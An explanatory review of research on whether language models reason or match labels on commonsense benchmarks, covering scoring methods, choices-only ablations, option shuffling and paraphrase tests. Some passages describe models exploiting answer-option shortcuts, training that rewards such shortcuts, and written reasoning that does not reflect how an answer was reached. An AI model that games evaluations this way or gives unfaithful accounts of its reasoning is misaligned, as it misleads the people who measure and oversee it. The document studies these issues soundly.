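# Whether aligned language models reason like humans or merely match labels on commonsense tasks

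## What the question means and how commonsense tasks are scored

A commonsense task is a question about everyday objects, events or people that most adults can answer without special knowledge. AI researchers use these tasks to test whether a program understands what it reads. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer most of them correctly, but researchers disagree about what this shows. The models may work out the answers, perhaps much as people do. They may also have learned which answers datasets tend to mark as correct.

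In the standard example, a reader sees the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and has to say what is too big. Nearly everyone says the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test built from such pairs, which they named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis on language understanding contained an early one. The pairing guards against guessing tricks, because a program that always picks the first noun, or otherwise ignores the changed word, gives the same answer to both sentences and so gets one wrong. Levesque and his colleagues argued that to beat chance, a program has to figure out what is going on, in this case whether the trophy is too big or the suitcase is too small.

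Later results weakened that argument. Language models passed 90% on the test in 2019, and Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that solving these puzzles is not a proxy for commonsense reasoning. Davis and Morgenstern, who both worked on the paper, had helped design the test. Some sentences contained giveaways (people repair roofs, not fallen trees), and the models' training text may have supplied other answers. A correct answer about the trophy is therefore consistent with several explanations of how the model reached it.

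A label is the answer that a dataset records as correct, such as an option letter or the word "unethical". Label matching means choosing an answer from cues that correlate with the correct label in the data, rather than from what makes the answer correct. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. An option's length or grammar can be one.

Reasoning is harder to define. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, reserve the word for a search through intermediate steps, in which earlier steps determine what comes next and when to stop. They would not count much of what commonsense tasks require as reasoning. One of their examples asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. The right option is "populated areas", and the association between the two phrases is enough to find it. For questions this short, a behavioural definition is more useful: a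 model reasons about a question if its answer changes when the relevant facts change and stays the same when irrelevant ones do. Outsiders can test this without knowing what happens inside the model. But a model with enough stored associations could also pass, at least on the variations that testers think to try.

Whether a model reasons like a human is a further question, and behaviour is again the safer basis for judging it, because psychologists have no single account of how people reason. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, review several. One line of research stresses mental shortcuts that work well in ordinary life but produce predictable errors. Another holds that people simulate possible situations in their heads. Dual-process theory divides thinking into quick judgments, often based on pattern recognition, and slow step-by-step analysis. The trophy sentence seems to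 call for quick judgment, since Kocijan and colleagues note that readers of a well-made pair can settle the pronoun automatically, before anyone points out that it was ambiguous. So pattern matching does not by itself show that a model reasons differently from people. The model should be judged by whether it shows the same pattern of successes and errors as they do.

These definitions allow at least four answers to the question of whether a model reasons like humans or matches labels. A model may rely on shortcuts. It may reason from the relevant facts but not like a person, struggling with questions that people find trivial and easily answering others that people get wrong. It may reason from the facts and make the same errors as people. Or it may share the associations of a hurried human reader, and so make human errors with little reasoning. A model may also behave differently from one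 question to the next.

### Six benchmarks and their labels

A benchmark is a fixed set of labeled questions that lets researchers compare models. Each question in the original Winograd Schema Challenge uses one sentence from a pair, and the model must choose which of two nouns the pronoun refers to. The most widely used version has only 273 sentences. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built a much larger descendant, *WinoGrande*, by having crowd workers write pairs in which a blank replaces the pronoun. It has about 44,000 questions, and people fill the blank correctly 94% of the time. The team also produced a smaller, harder set by discarding questions that simple classifiers could answer. That filter sometimes removed only one sentence of a pair, so about a third of the questions in the harder set have no twin and lack the protection a twin gives against guessing tricks.

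Each question in *HellaSwag* gives the beginning of a video caption or how-to article and four possible endings. One is the real continuation, and a language model wrote the other three. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) kept machine-written endings that fooled a classifier but that people found implausible. Human accuracy is 95.6%, though critics have since found flawed items.

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) has 12,247 questions, each with five short options. It takes four of the options from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and all four have the same relation to the thing in the question. For instance, a river has waterfalls, bridges and valleys, but only a waterfall is a place where you can hold up a cup to catch water. People answer 88.9% of the questions correctly.

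*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced Social IQa, a set of some 38,000 questions. Each describes a social situation, asks about the motives, feelings or next steps of someone in it, and gives three possible answers. People get 84 to 87% right. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) covers the physical world. Each question pairs a practical goal with two proposed ways of reaching it, and in roughly 60% of cases the two differ by only a word or two. For example, one question is whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a trash bag or a tin can. People choose correctly 94.9% of the time.

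The labels come from people, who sometimes disagree. Five crowd workers voted on each test question in Social IQa. In CommonsenseQA, the question's writer had an answer in mind, and the question was kept if at least one of two checkers picked it. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) gathered new plausibility ratings for 125 questions from each dataset. The recorded answers averaged 3.86 in Social IQa and 4.23 in CommonsenseQA, while the highest-rated options averaged 3.98 and 4.33. These gaps are small, but they mean that on some questions the new raters preferred an option the dataset marks as wrong. A model that scored 100% would have to match the labels on those questions too. Common sense alone would not let it do that, but exposure to the labels might. WinoGrande's validation labels, for example, are public, and *WinoWhat* (2025)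 explains that researchers usually report results on that set of 1,267 questions because the test labels are secret.

### Scoring one question in two ways

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers need a rule for turning those probabilities into an answer, and the two main rules can give different results.

Log-likelihood scoring takes as the model's answer the option whose text the model finds most probable after the question. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the procedure. The program appends an option to the question, runs the model once, reads off the probability of each token in the option given everything before it, and adds up the logarithms:

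log P(option | question) = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

It repeats this for every option and picks the highest total.

Suppose the question is how to stop a door from slamming in the wind. Option A is "Oil it", option B is "Push a rubber wedge under it", and the label is B. For simplicity, each word counts as one token. An imaginary model gives the words of A the probabilities 0.02 and 0.5, whose product is 0.01. It gives the words of B the probabilities 0.05, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, whose product is 0.0008. The natural logarithms of these products are −4.61 and −7.13. A's is higher, so A counts as the model's answer and the model scores zero.

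This is partly because B is longer, and every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a note from the research group behind a widely used testing program, describes three corrections. Two divide the total by the option's length, in tokens or in bytes (for plain English text, a byte is a character). The third subtracts the logarithm of the probability that the option would have had without the question, so that a phrase doesn't score higher just for being common. In our example, the imaginary model gives "Oil it" a probability of 0.002 without the question and the wedge answer 0.00001.

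| Scoring rule | "Oil it" | "Push a rubber wedge under it" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw total | −4.61 | −7.13 | A (wrong) |
| Total divided by tokens | −2.30 | −1.19 | B (right) |
| Total divided by characters | −0.77 | −0.25 | B (right) |
| Total minus log-probability without the question | 1.61 | 4.38 | B (right) |

The model is identical in all four rows. Dividing by length does not always help. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that it often over-corrects and favours long answers. This could happen because the later words of a long phrase may be easy to predict from the earlier ones, which raises the average whether or not the phrase answers the question. Winograd-style questions can avoid the problem. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, notes that the program can put each noun into WinoGrande's blank and compare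 the probability of the same remaining words, so there is no difference in length to correct.

In generation scoring, the prompt lists all the options, usually with letters, and the model is scored on the answer it writes. After the door question, the two options and the word "Answer:", the imaginary model might give "B" a probability of 0.65, "A" 0.30 and everything else 0.05. If it always writes its most probable token, it writes B and scores one. If it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, it is right 65% of the time. An assistant often writes several sentences first, and a program then searches them for the letter. The program can mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly.

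There are also mixed forms. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares three log-likelihood formats, in which the options are hidden, listed with letters, or listed without them, and shows that two complete testing setups can rank the same six models in largely opposite orders. The important difference for label matching is whether the model sees the options. It needs to see them to compare them or rule any out, but seeing them also lets it exploit the fact that one is longer or more carefully worded than the rest.

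Researchers often choose a scoring method for convenience. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) recommends showing the options for most questions, but describes log-likelihood as a natural fit for fill-in-the-gap items and for models that have not yet learned to answer questions on request. Biderman and colleagues point out that many commercial models do not reveal the probabilities that log-likelihood scoring needs. Researchers can score those models only by generation. A comparison between a raw model and a finished assistant can therefore partly reflect a difference in scoring rules.

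### From base model to aligned model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It may follow a question with another question instead of an answer, so testers commonly put a few solved examples before the question they want answered. Qian and colleagues use five. Alignment training then turns a base model into an assistant. Calling a model "aligned" means only that it has been through this training, not that its values are good.

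Developers usually combine three methods. In instruction tuning, they train the model to predict good responses to requests. The training data may include questions and labels from public benchmarks. In preference training, people or other models compare two responses to the same request, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning on graded answers, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes every step in the successful attempts more likely, including any bad steps.

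All three leave open how the model reaches its answers. What it learns from a reward depends a great deal on the training questions. If the longest option is correct in 700 of 1,000 questions, and each correct answer earns one point, a model that always picks the longest option earns 700 points. One that works out the answers but gets 50 wrong earns 950. Training therefore favours working them out, but only because of the 300 questions where the longest option is wrong; on the other 700, picking the longest earns at least as much. A model that works out the easy questions and picks the longest option on the hard ones may do better than either. If the training set consisted of complete Winograd pairs, no cue outside the switched word could earn more than half the points, so the pressure to use the sentence would be far stronger.

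Rewarding a model's explanation as well as its answer does not settle whether it reasons like a human or merely matches labels, because a readable explanation can play no part in producing the answer. Leelawat and Griffin describe DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, as trained with rewards for structured and readable reasoning in addition to correct final answers.

### What each explanation predicts

If accuracy on the original questions cannot distinguish between the explanations, changing the questions might. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation in its pure form.

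| What the experimenter does | Label matching | Reasoning unlike people's | Human-like reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the question and keeps the options | Accuracy stays well above chance if the cue is in the options | Accuracy drops to about chance | Accuracy drops to what people manage from the options alone |
| Rewords the question without changing the facts | The answer changes if the new wording disturbs the cue | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same, except where the wording also misleads people |
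| Alters a relevant fact | The answer stays the same unless the cue changes too | The answer changes to fit the new fact | The answer changes, with slips where people slip |
| Edits the written reasoning | The answer stays the same | The answer follows the edited steps, if the model relies on them | The same, so this test does not bear on likeness to people |
| Compares errors with people's | Errors fall where the cue misleads | Errors fall on different questions from people's | Errors fall on the same questions and favour the same wrong options |

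A choices-only test deletes the question and leaves only the answer options. It is a form of ablation, which means removing part of an input, a training set or a model to see what depended on it. A model can fail this test and still be matching labels, because some shortcuts connect the question to an option. Levesque and colleagues give the example of a racecar that zoomed past a school bus "because it was going so fast". The words "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in ordinary text, so a program can work out what "it" refers to from that association alone. They advise replacing the racecar with a delivery truck.

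Rewording the question and changing a relevant fact work best as tests when used together. A model that never changes its answer passes every rewording test, and one that reacts to any change will often look sensitive to facts. In the trophy example, changing the brown suitcase to a red one should not affect the answer, but changing "big" to "small" should reverse it. A model that gets both right has met the definition of reasoning on that item, though an item this famous may be in its training text.

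Written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is the series of steps a model writes before its answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. If an experimenter changes a step to say that the suitcase is too big, and the model still answers "the trophy", the written steps probably did not determine the answer. But the model may have computed the answer internally before writing the steps, or detected the error and disregarded it. An unchanged answer is therefore stronger evidence that the written steps are unfaithful than that the model did not reason.

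Of the items in the table, only comparisons of errors can show that a model resembles people. Similar total scores can't show this, because two test-takers can each get 90% and miss entirely different questions. Researchers compare which questions models and people get wrong and which wrong options they choose. They also look for content effects, which are changes in accuracy caused by subject matter that is irrelevant to the logic of the problem. People show these effects when, for instance, they accept a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true. A model trained on human writing might show the same weakness because it reasons as people do, or just because it has absorbed which conclusions people tend to write down.

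## Experiments that remove the question and keep the answers

In a partial-input test, researchers withhold information that anyone should need to answer a question and check whether the score falls to chance. The choices-only test is the version for multiple-choice questions. If a model sees only the four options and scores far above 25%, something about the options in that dataset predicts the label. This doesn't prove that the model was matching labels when it answered the full questions, and most of the argument over these experiments is about whether that inference is justified.

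### Origins in language-inference datasets

The test comes from natural language inference, a task in which a program reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether it makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true, false or neither. In 2018 several research groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone, even though the correct label depends on the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) recount in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that one such classifier scored 35 points higher on SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, than a program that always gives the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that left clues to the labels. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that "no", "sleeping" and "cat" often appeared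 in hypotheses that contradicted the premise.

In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco and colleagues (2021) retrained language models on incomplete versions of four commonsense datasets. On PIQA and a test of everyday argument, these models scored close to models that had the full questions.

These experiments all trained a new model on the incomplete input. Elazar and colleagues point out that this only shows which cues a dataset contains, because a model trained on full questions may have learned something else. More recent experiments instead put the incomplete input in a finished model's prompt. This comes closer to testing the model people care about, but models rarely receive a list of answers without a question, so a strange result may only reflect the unusual input.

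### HellaSwag without its contexts

A sample HellaSwag question in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) opens with a short text, called the context, about a woman outdoors with a bucket and a dog that doesn't want a bath. In the correct ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. In the wrong ones, she rinses the bucket with soap and blow-dries the dog's head, uses a hose to stop something getting soapy, or climbs into a bath tub with the dog. Someone who had not seen the context could still rule out the endings with the bucket and the hose, which are odd in almost any story, and would then have an even chance of guessing correctly between the other two.

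In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set for flaws. Gemini flagged grammatical errors or typos in at least one wrong ending for 68.6% of the questions, but in only 24.1% of the correct endings. It also flagged 85.1% of the questions for having at least one wrong ending that made no sense on its own, such as one recommending "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats. This last figure is less reliable than the others, because two people who checked 100 of the questions agreed about nonsensical endings only 40% of the time. They agreed about the grammar of wrong endings 73% of the time, and Gemini agreed with each of them about as often.

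The errors come largely from the age of the models that Zellers and colleagues used to build the dataset. The original GPT wrote the wrong endings, which then had to get past a BERT-Large classifier. Both models were the best of their kind in 2019. Later models write much better English than GPT did, so they can probably spot mistakes easily that BERT-Large missed.

Chizhov and colleagues then removed the contexts. They tested eight small models, nearly all of them base models, and two larger aligned ones, Qwen 2.5 32B and OLMo 2 32B. On average, 68% of answers stayed the same when the context was missing. When "Lorem ipsum" filler text took its place, about 65% did. The results for the two larger models, as percentages of all questions, were:

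| Model and scoring method | Right both times | Right only with context | Right only without context | Same wrong answer | Two different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, log-likelihood | 60 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 32B, log-likelihood | 64 | 23 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, generation | 67 | 25 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| OLMo 2 32B, generation | 45 | 41 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

(Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

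Under log-likelihood scoring, Qwen got 84% of the questions right with the context and 62% without it. It got 60% right both ways, so it did not need the context for 60 of those 84 points. Some of this was luck. If Qwen guessed at random whenever the endings did not help it choose, it would have had to identify about 49% of the answers from the endings alone to score 62%. That is still a large share for a test of whether a model can work out what happens next.

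The agreement rate does not establish Chizhov and colleagues' conclusion that, for most HellaSwag questions, models use nothing in the context beyond what the endings already provide. A model could read every context and always answer correctly, yet still pick the correct ending 62% of the time when the context is missing. Its answers with and without the context would then agree 62% of the time, close to the average that Chizhov and colleagues found. Agreement will be high whenever the correct answer can be identified from the endings alone, whether or not a model relies on this when it has the context.

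The other columns show more clearly whether models use the context. Without the context, Qwen got about 39% of the questions wrong. Adding it corrected 24 of those 39 percentage points, or roughly six errors in ten, so Qwen was clearly using it. An unchanged wrong answer is better evidence that a model ignored the context, because the model kept an ending that the context should have ruled out. These made up 12% of Qwen's answers under log-likelihood scoring but only 3% under generation scoring. For Pythia, a small base model, they made up 39%. Unchanged wrong answers also count against the idea that the models had simply memorised the labels, which would not produce the same wrong answer twice.

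The scoring method affected OLMo's accuracy much more without the context than with it. With the context, OLMo was right 87% of the time under log-likelihood scoring and 86% under generation scoring. Without it, those figures were 65% and 50%. The share of OLMo's answers that stayed the same when the context was removed was also lower under generation scoring, at 50% compared with 74%. Qwen's share barely differed, at 70% compared with 71%, so the results don't clearly show that models rely less on the endings when they have to write an answer. Given this difference between the two models, the safest conclusion is that no single number describes how much a model needs the context.

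Some of the cues are easy to identify, such as the length of the ending. The small model Llama 3.2 1B got 72% of questions right when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when it was not. The models also seem to use many of the same cues, since all ten answered the same 18% of questions correctly without the context.

Chizhov and colleagues turned their checks into a software package, BenCheck, and ran it on three more datasets with Google's Gemma 3 12B. One was the English part of Global PIQA, a newer multilingual dataset of questions about the physical world.

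| Benchmark | Chance | Score with the question | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Global PIQA | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% |

WinoGrande's answers were hard to guess from the options alone because the options are just two nouns, and often each noun is the answer to one sentence of a pair. But Gemma did not do much better when it was given the sentences, so the result doesn't show how stronger models solve them.

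PIQA's choices-only results look as bad as HellaSwag's, but its options often describe a whole procedure. In the pillow question from the previous section, the options were blowing into a trash bag and blowing into a tin can. The can is a poor idea whatever the goal, because nobody can inflate it. A model that rejects it without seeing the goal may be using the physical common sense that PIQA is meant to test. A high choices-only score can therefore come from knowledge as well as from giveaways like bad grammar.

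### How models guess

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) was an early attempt to explain how language models can choose correct answers without seeing the questions. It gave four models only the answer options from three datasets: HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects such as history and law). The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 scored 58.5%. All four models are now far behind the best, but the paper is still useful because it tests three explanations for how the models did this.

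Models may do well on choices-only tests, which show the options without the question, because they have memorised the answers. To check this, researchers showed the models the question but made the options useless by replacing all four with the correct answer, leaving them blank or dropping them. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could then do well, and almost none did. This doesn't rule out memory of the answer's wording, because a model that had seen the wording but not the letter would fail this test and could still recognise the answer in a choices-only test.

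The models might also have succeeded because some options look right on their own. To test this, Balepur and his colleagues had the models judge each option separately as true or false. If a model accepted two options and one was correct, it earned half a point, as if it had guessed between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have been comparing them. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better judging endings one at a time, as one would expect if many wrong endings contain obvious mistakes. In a further experiment, T5, an older and smaller model, was trained on HellaSwag endings alone and learned to pick the correct one 72.1% of the time, but similar training on ARC barely raised its accuracy above the baseline. A model can therefore learn the HellaSwag cues from the dataset, while success on ARC seems to require knowledge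 from elsewhere.

The third explanation was that models work out the missing question. Chizhov and colleagues give a HellaSwag example whose four endings involve wrapping skis, ripping off tiles, holding a Rubik's cube and pulling up roofing. Two are about roofs, so the missing context is probably about a man on a roof, and it is. In the 2024 experiments, Balepur and colleagues told models to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing an option directly. On ARC, they looked at 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question and picked the correct option. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the original.

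In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 newer models on ARC, MMLU and a set of graduate-level questions. Every model scored well above chance when given only the answer choices, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models write out their reasoning helped more often when they could see the question. It improved accuracy on full questions in 25 or 27 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset (the paper gives both numbers), compared with 15 when the models saw only the choices.

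The 2025 paper also analysed 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models on ARC, and sorted what they contained into five strategies:

- recalling facts about the options
- eliminating options that are false
- noticing patterns, such as three of the four options being non-renewable resources
- guessing the question
- using shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

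Some cases combine several of these. Given only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model reasoned that the question was probably about renewable resources and chose trees. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. The engine was correct, but the missing question was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which would also be correct, Gemini chose the bottle.

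It is fair to call the engine answer label matching, since being the odd one out has nothing to do with releasing heat. The trees answer is less clear, because it drew on a true fact about trees as well as on patterns in what examiners like to ask.

When the models guessed a question and chose the correct ARC answer, the question matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong answer. The models may have succeeded by recovering the question, or they may have chosen an answer first and written a question to fit it. For example, a model might settle on "trees" for some other reason and then write a question to which "trees" is the answer. If "trees" is correct, that question has a good chance of matching the original. The gap would appear either way, and whether the written reasoning is faithful is a separate question.

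The 83% covers only cases where a model tried to guess the question and got the answer right, so it doesn't mean that models can usually reconstruct questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) gives a better idea of the overall rate, though for medical questions. It tested whether twelve current models could reconstruct each question from its four options, and the strongest succeeded about 25% of the time.

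Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used this distinction to count shortcuts more strictly. They had three strong models answer each item from the options alone and guess the missing question. An item counted as having a shortcut only if the models found the answer but their guess did not match the original question. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of items correctly from the options, but only 6% of items met the stricter definition. That share was much higher on HellaSwag, at 31%, and no lower on GoldenSwag, a version of HellaSwag that other researchers had cleaned up, at 34%.

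They also found that ten models scored lower on many of the items with shortcuts. The models averaged 74% on these items and 79% on the rest in HellaSwag, 70% and 78% in CommonsenseQA, and 86% and 92% in PIQA. If shortcuts were the main reason for the models' success, they should have scored higher on the items with shortcuts. The comparison is not decisive, because a question that is hard to guess from its options may also be hard to answer.

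Balepur and colleagues note that people taking exams use many of these strategies too. But neither they nor Chizhov and colleagues gave people the same options without the questions. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether people would score below 55.7% on ARC, or whether people and models would get the same items right.

### Whether models ignore a question they can see

Srikanth and Rudinger imagine a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. This person has to cheat if the teacher hides half of each problem, but may do the work properly when the whole problem is visible. The choices-only tests described so far hide the question from models, while most claims about label matching concern what models do when they can see it.

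Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether a language inference model uses the premise even when it could guess the label without it. They mostly picked examples that a model could get right without the premise, then rewrote part of the text so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she was in a lush green field, so the hypothesis was false. In the new premise she was on an ox in the Sahara, so it was true. A model that had learned to associate this hypothesis with "false" would now be wrong. They wrote 600 such examples and tested RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on the original, flawed data. It was right 75 to 90% of the time for most kinds of change, but only 42% of the time when the label changed from "neither" to "true". So it had learned to use the premise despite the cues in the hypothesis, though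 not reliably.

Elazar and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion with a method that took less work. They kept the hypothesis and replaced the premise with one from an unrelated example, such as "The dog barked." An attentive model should then stop answering "true" or "false", because the two sentences are now unrelated. Across ten datasets, the failure rate depended mainly on the dataset. As they added more solved examples to GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy on the ordinary test rose but it became less attentive, so a rising score can go with more reliance on shortcuts.

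Balepur and Rudinger (2024) come closest to a direct test on commonsense questions in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*. They searched six datasets, including CommonsenseQA, PIQA and Social IQa, for pairs of questions in which the correct answer to each was a wrong option in the other. They then gave both questions the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun correct for one and the rain for the other. As with the Winograd pairs, a model that uses only the options cannot score above 50%.

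Balepur and Rudinger tested twelve models on the resulting 820 questions. If some of the models had owed their high scores to shortcuts, they should have dropped down the ranking, but none dropped far. The ranking on the new questions correlated with the original one at 0.88 or 0.91, depending on how many solved examples the prompt contained, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that the models did not rank highly just because they could exploit the answer options.

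That is good evidence that no model relied on shortcuts much more than the others. It is weaker evidence that the models didn't use shortcuts at all, because if all twelve relied on them to a similar degree, their scores would fall together and their ranking would stay the same. The six datasets also did not include HellaSwag, where the evidence for shortcuts is strongest.

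## Experiments that reword the question or change the options

Hiding the question gives a model an unusual input, so many researchers edit the question or the options instead. Some edits, such as paraphrasing the question or reordering the options, should not change the answer. Others should, such as changing "big" to "small" in the trophy sentence or replacing the correct option with "none of the others".

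When an edit should change the answer, a model's score depends heavily on whether the test counts single sentences or pairs, where a pair counts only if both answers are right. Suppose a test has 100 Winograd pairs, or 200 sentences. A model that ignores the changed word gets exactly one sentence in each pair right, so it scores 50% by sentence and 0% by pair. A model that scores 80% by sentence has made 40 errors, which could affect anywhere from 20 to 40 pairs, so its score by pair could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

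| Model | Sentences right (of 200) | Pairs fully right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the changed word | 100 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | about 100 | about 25 |
| 80% by item, errors two to a pair | 160 | 80 |
| 80% by item, errors all in different pairs | 160 | 60 |

In the last row, the model gave the same answer to both sentences in 40 of the 100 pairs, as it would if it ignored the changed word. WinoGrande's twin sentences would allow this kind of scoring because they share the same two options and about 70% of their words, according to *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025). But the usual WinoGrande score counts single sentences, so it can't distinguish the last two rows.

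### Moving the options around

The simplest edit changes the order of the options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to choose whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. The model answered "A" in all four orders tested, so it was right only when heat came first. The content of the options still had some influence, because when heat was in another position, the model gave it 32 to 44% of the probability, compared with 56 to 68% for the option in position A. A test that used only the order with heat first would have credited the model with knowing the answer.

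Early studies found that the order of the answer options could matter a lot. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, whose results *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises, reported accuracy gaps of roughly 13 to 75% between orderings. They suspected that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices. Tamba's July 2026 results fit this idea. Tamba tried every order on four commercial models and could detect a preference for certain positions only when a model's accuracy was between about 60 and 95%. Above that, the model was unsure about too few questions for a preference to show.

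Option order affects strong models much less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 went from right to wrong, or the reverse, on only 0.5 to 6.2% of questions, compared with 25 to 30% for small models. Gains and losses were about equal, which the researchers took as a sign of random variation. A preference for one letter could produce the same balance, because shuffling moves the correct answer onto that letter about as often as off it. But the models chose the five letters about equally often, which makes such a preference unlikely. Some answers would probably have changed if the researchers had repeated the questions without shuffling.

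The letters are only one cause of order effects in weaker models. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gave two mid-sized models questions with 20 options. It identified the three options that each model considered likely, kept them in place with the same letters, and shuffled the rest. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 6.0% of Gemma 4 12B's, compared with 17.8% and 11.0% for a full shuffle. So the order of options that a model considers unlikely can affect which of the likely ones it picks, which is hard to regard as reasoning about the question.

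However, a model can pass a shuffling test and still rely on shortcuts, because any clues in an option's wording remain when the option moves. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) had models answer legal questions from the options alone, and moved the correct option through all four positions. Average accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of accuracy with the original order.

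### Rewording the question

*WinoWhat* is the best-known paraphrase test for commonsense. Gevers and her colleagues rewrote WinoGrande's validation sentences so that the blank came at the end. They used language models to generate candidate rewrites, chose among them, corrected many by hand and dropped 82 flawed items. All ten models they tested, from the open Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families, did worse on the rewritten sentences than on the originals.

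| Model | Original sentences | Paraphrased sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |

These losses are substantial, given that chance accuracy is 50%. Llama 2 70B fell from 28 points above chance to 20. The team concluded that WinoGrande makes models look better at reasoning than they are.

The team found little sign that the models' scores fell because they had memorised the original wording. Pythia's training text contains none of the validation sentences, yet the largest Pythia model's score still fell from 63% to 52%. The training text of the first LLaMA models contains 22 of the sentences, but the models did not do significantly better on those.

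Memorisation seems to matter more for the older Winograd Schema Challenge, whose sentences appear widely online. The team paraphrased 100 of these sentences and 100 from WinoGrande's test set, whose labels are secret. Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 88% to 66% on the Winograd sentences but only from 79% to 70% on the WinoGrande ones. These figures are rough because each set has only 100 sentences, but nearly all the other models also fell further on the Winograd sentences.

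A more serious problem is that the paraphrase also changed which words the researchers scored. In WinoGrande's format, the trophy sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because the ___ is too big." The usual method fills the blank with each noun and compares how probable the following words, "is too big", are. A paraphrase in the style of WinoWhat might be "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase, and the thing that is too big is the ___." Nothing comes after the blank, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the nouns themselves. A noun can therefore score higher because it is more common, or lower because it is longer.

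Gevers and her colleagues think their scoring is the better measure because it directly measures which noun the model predicts. They also suggest that the change in scoring could explain the drop, in which case the drop is weak evidence about whether models understand paraphrases. Scoring both versions by generation, with the two nouns listed, would remove most of the difference. Some paraphrases may also have been awkward, since three checkers unanimously accepted only 85 of the 100 sampled.

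It is also unclear whether current models would show the same drop. Even *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) used WinoWhat only on open models from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and did so to see whether it predicts performance on other tasks.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) provides better evidence about GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from a related edit, adding irrelevant text to questions. The models' total accuracy changed by about two points at most. According to the paper, total accuracy can stay steady while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Pair scoring addresses this weakness.

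### When the format hides ability

A change of format can also raise scores. Researchers have often tested models on Social IQa, the dataset about motives and feelings, by scoring each answer's log-likelihood without showing the model the alternatives. Borchmann's *In Case You Missed It* compared this with listing all three options in the prompt. Listing them raised Llama 3 70B's score from 51.2% to 72.9%, and the largest gain was about 24%. The best models came within about 5% of human performance.

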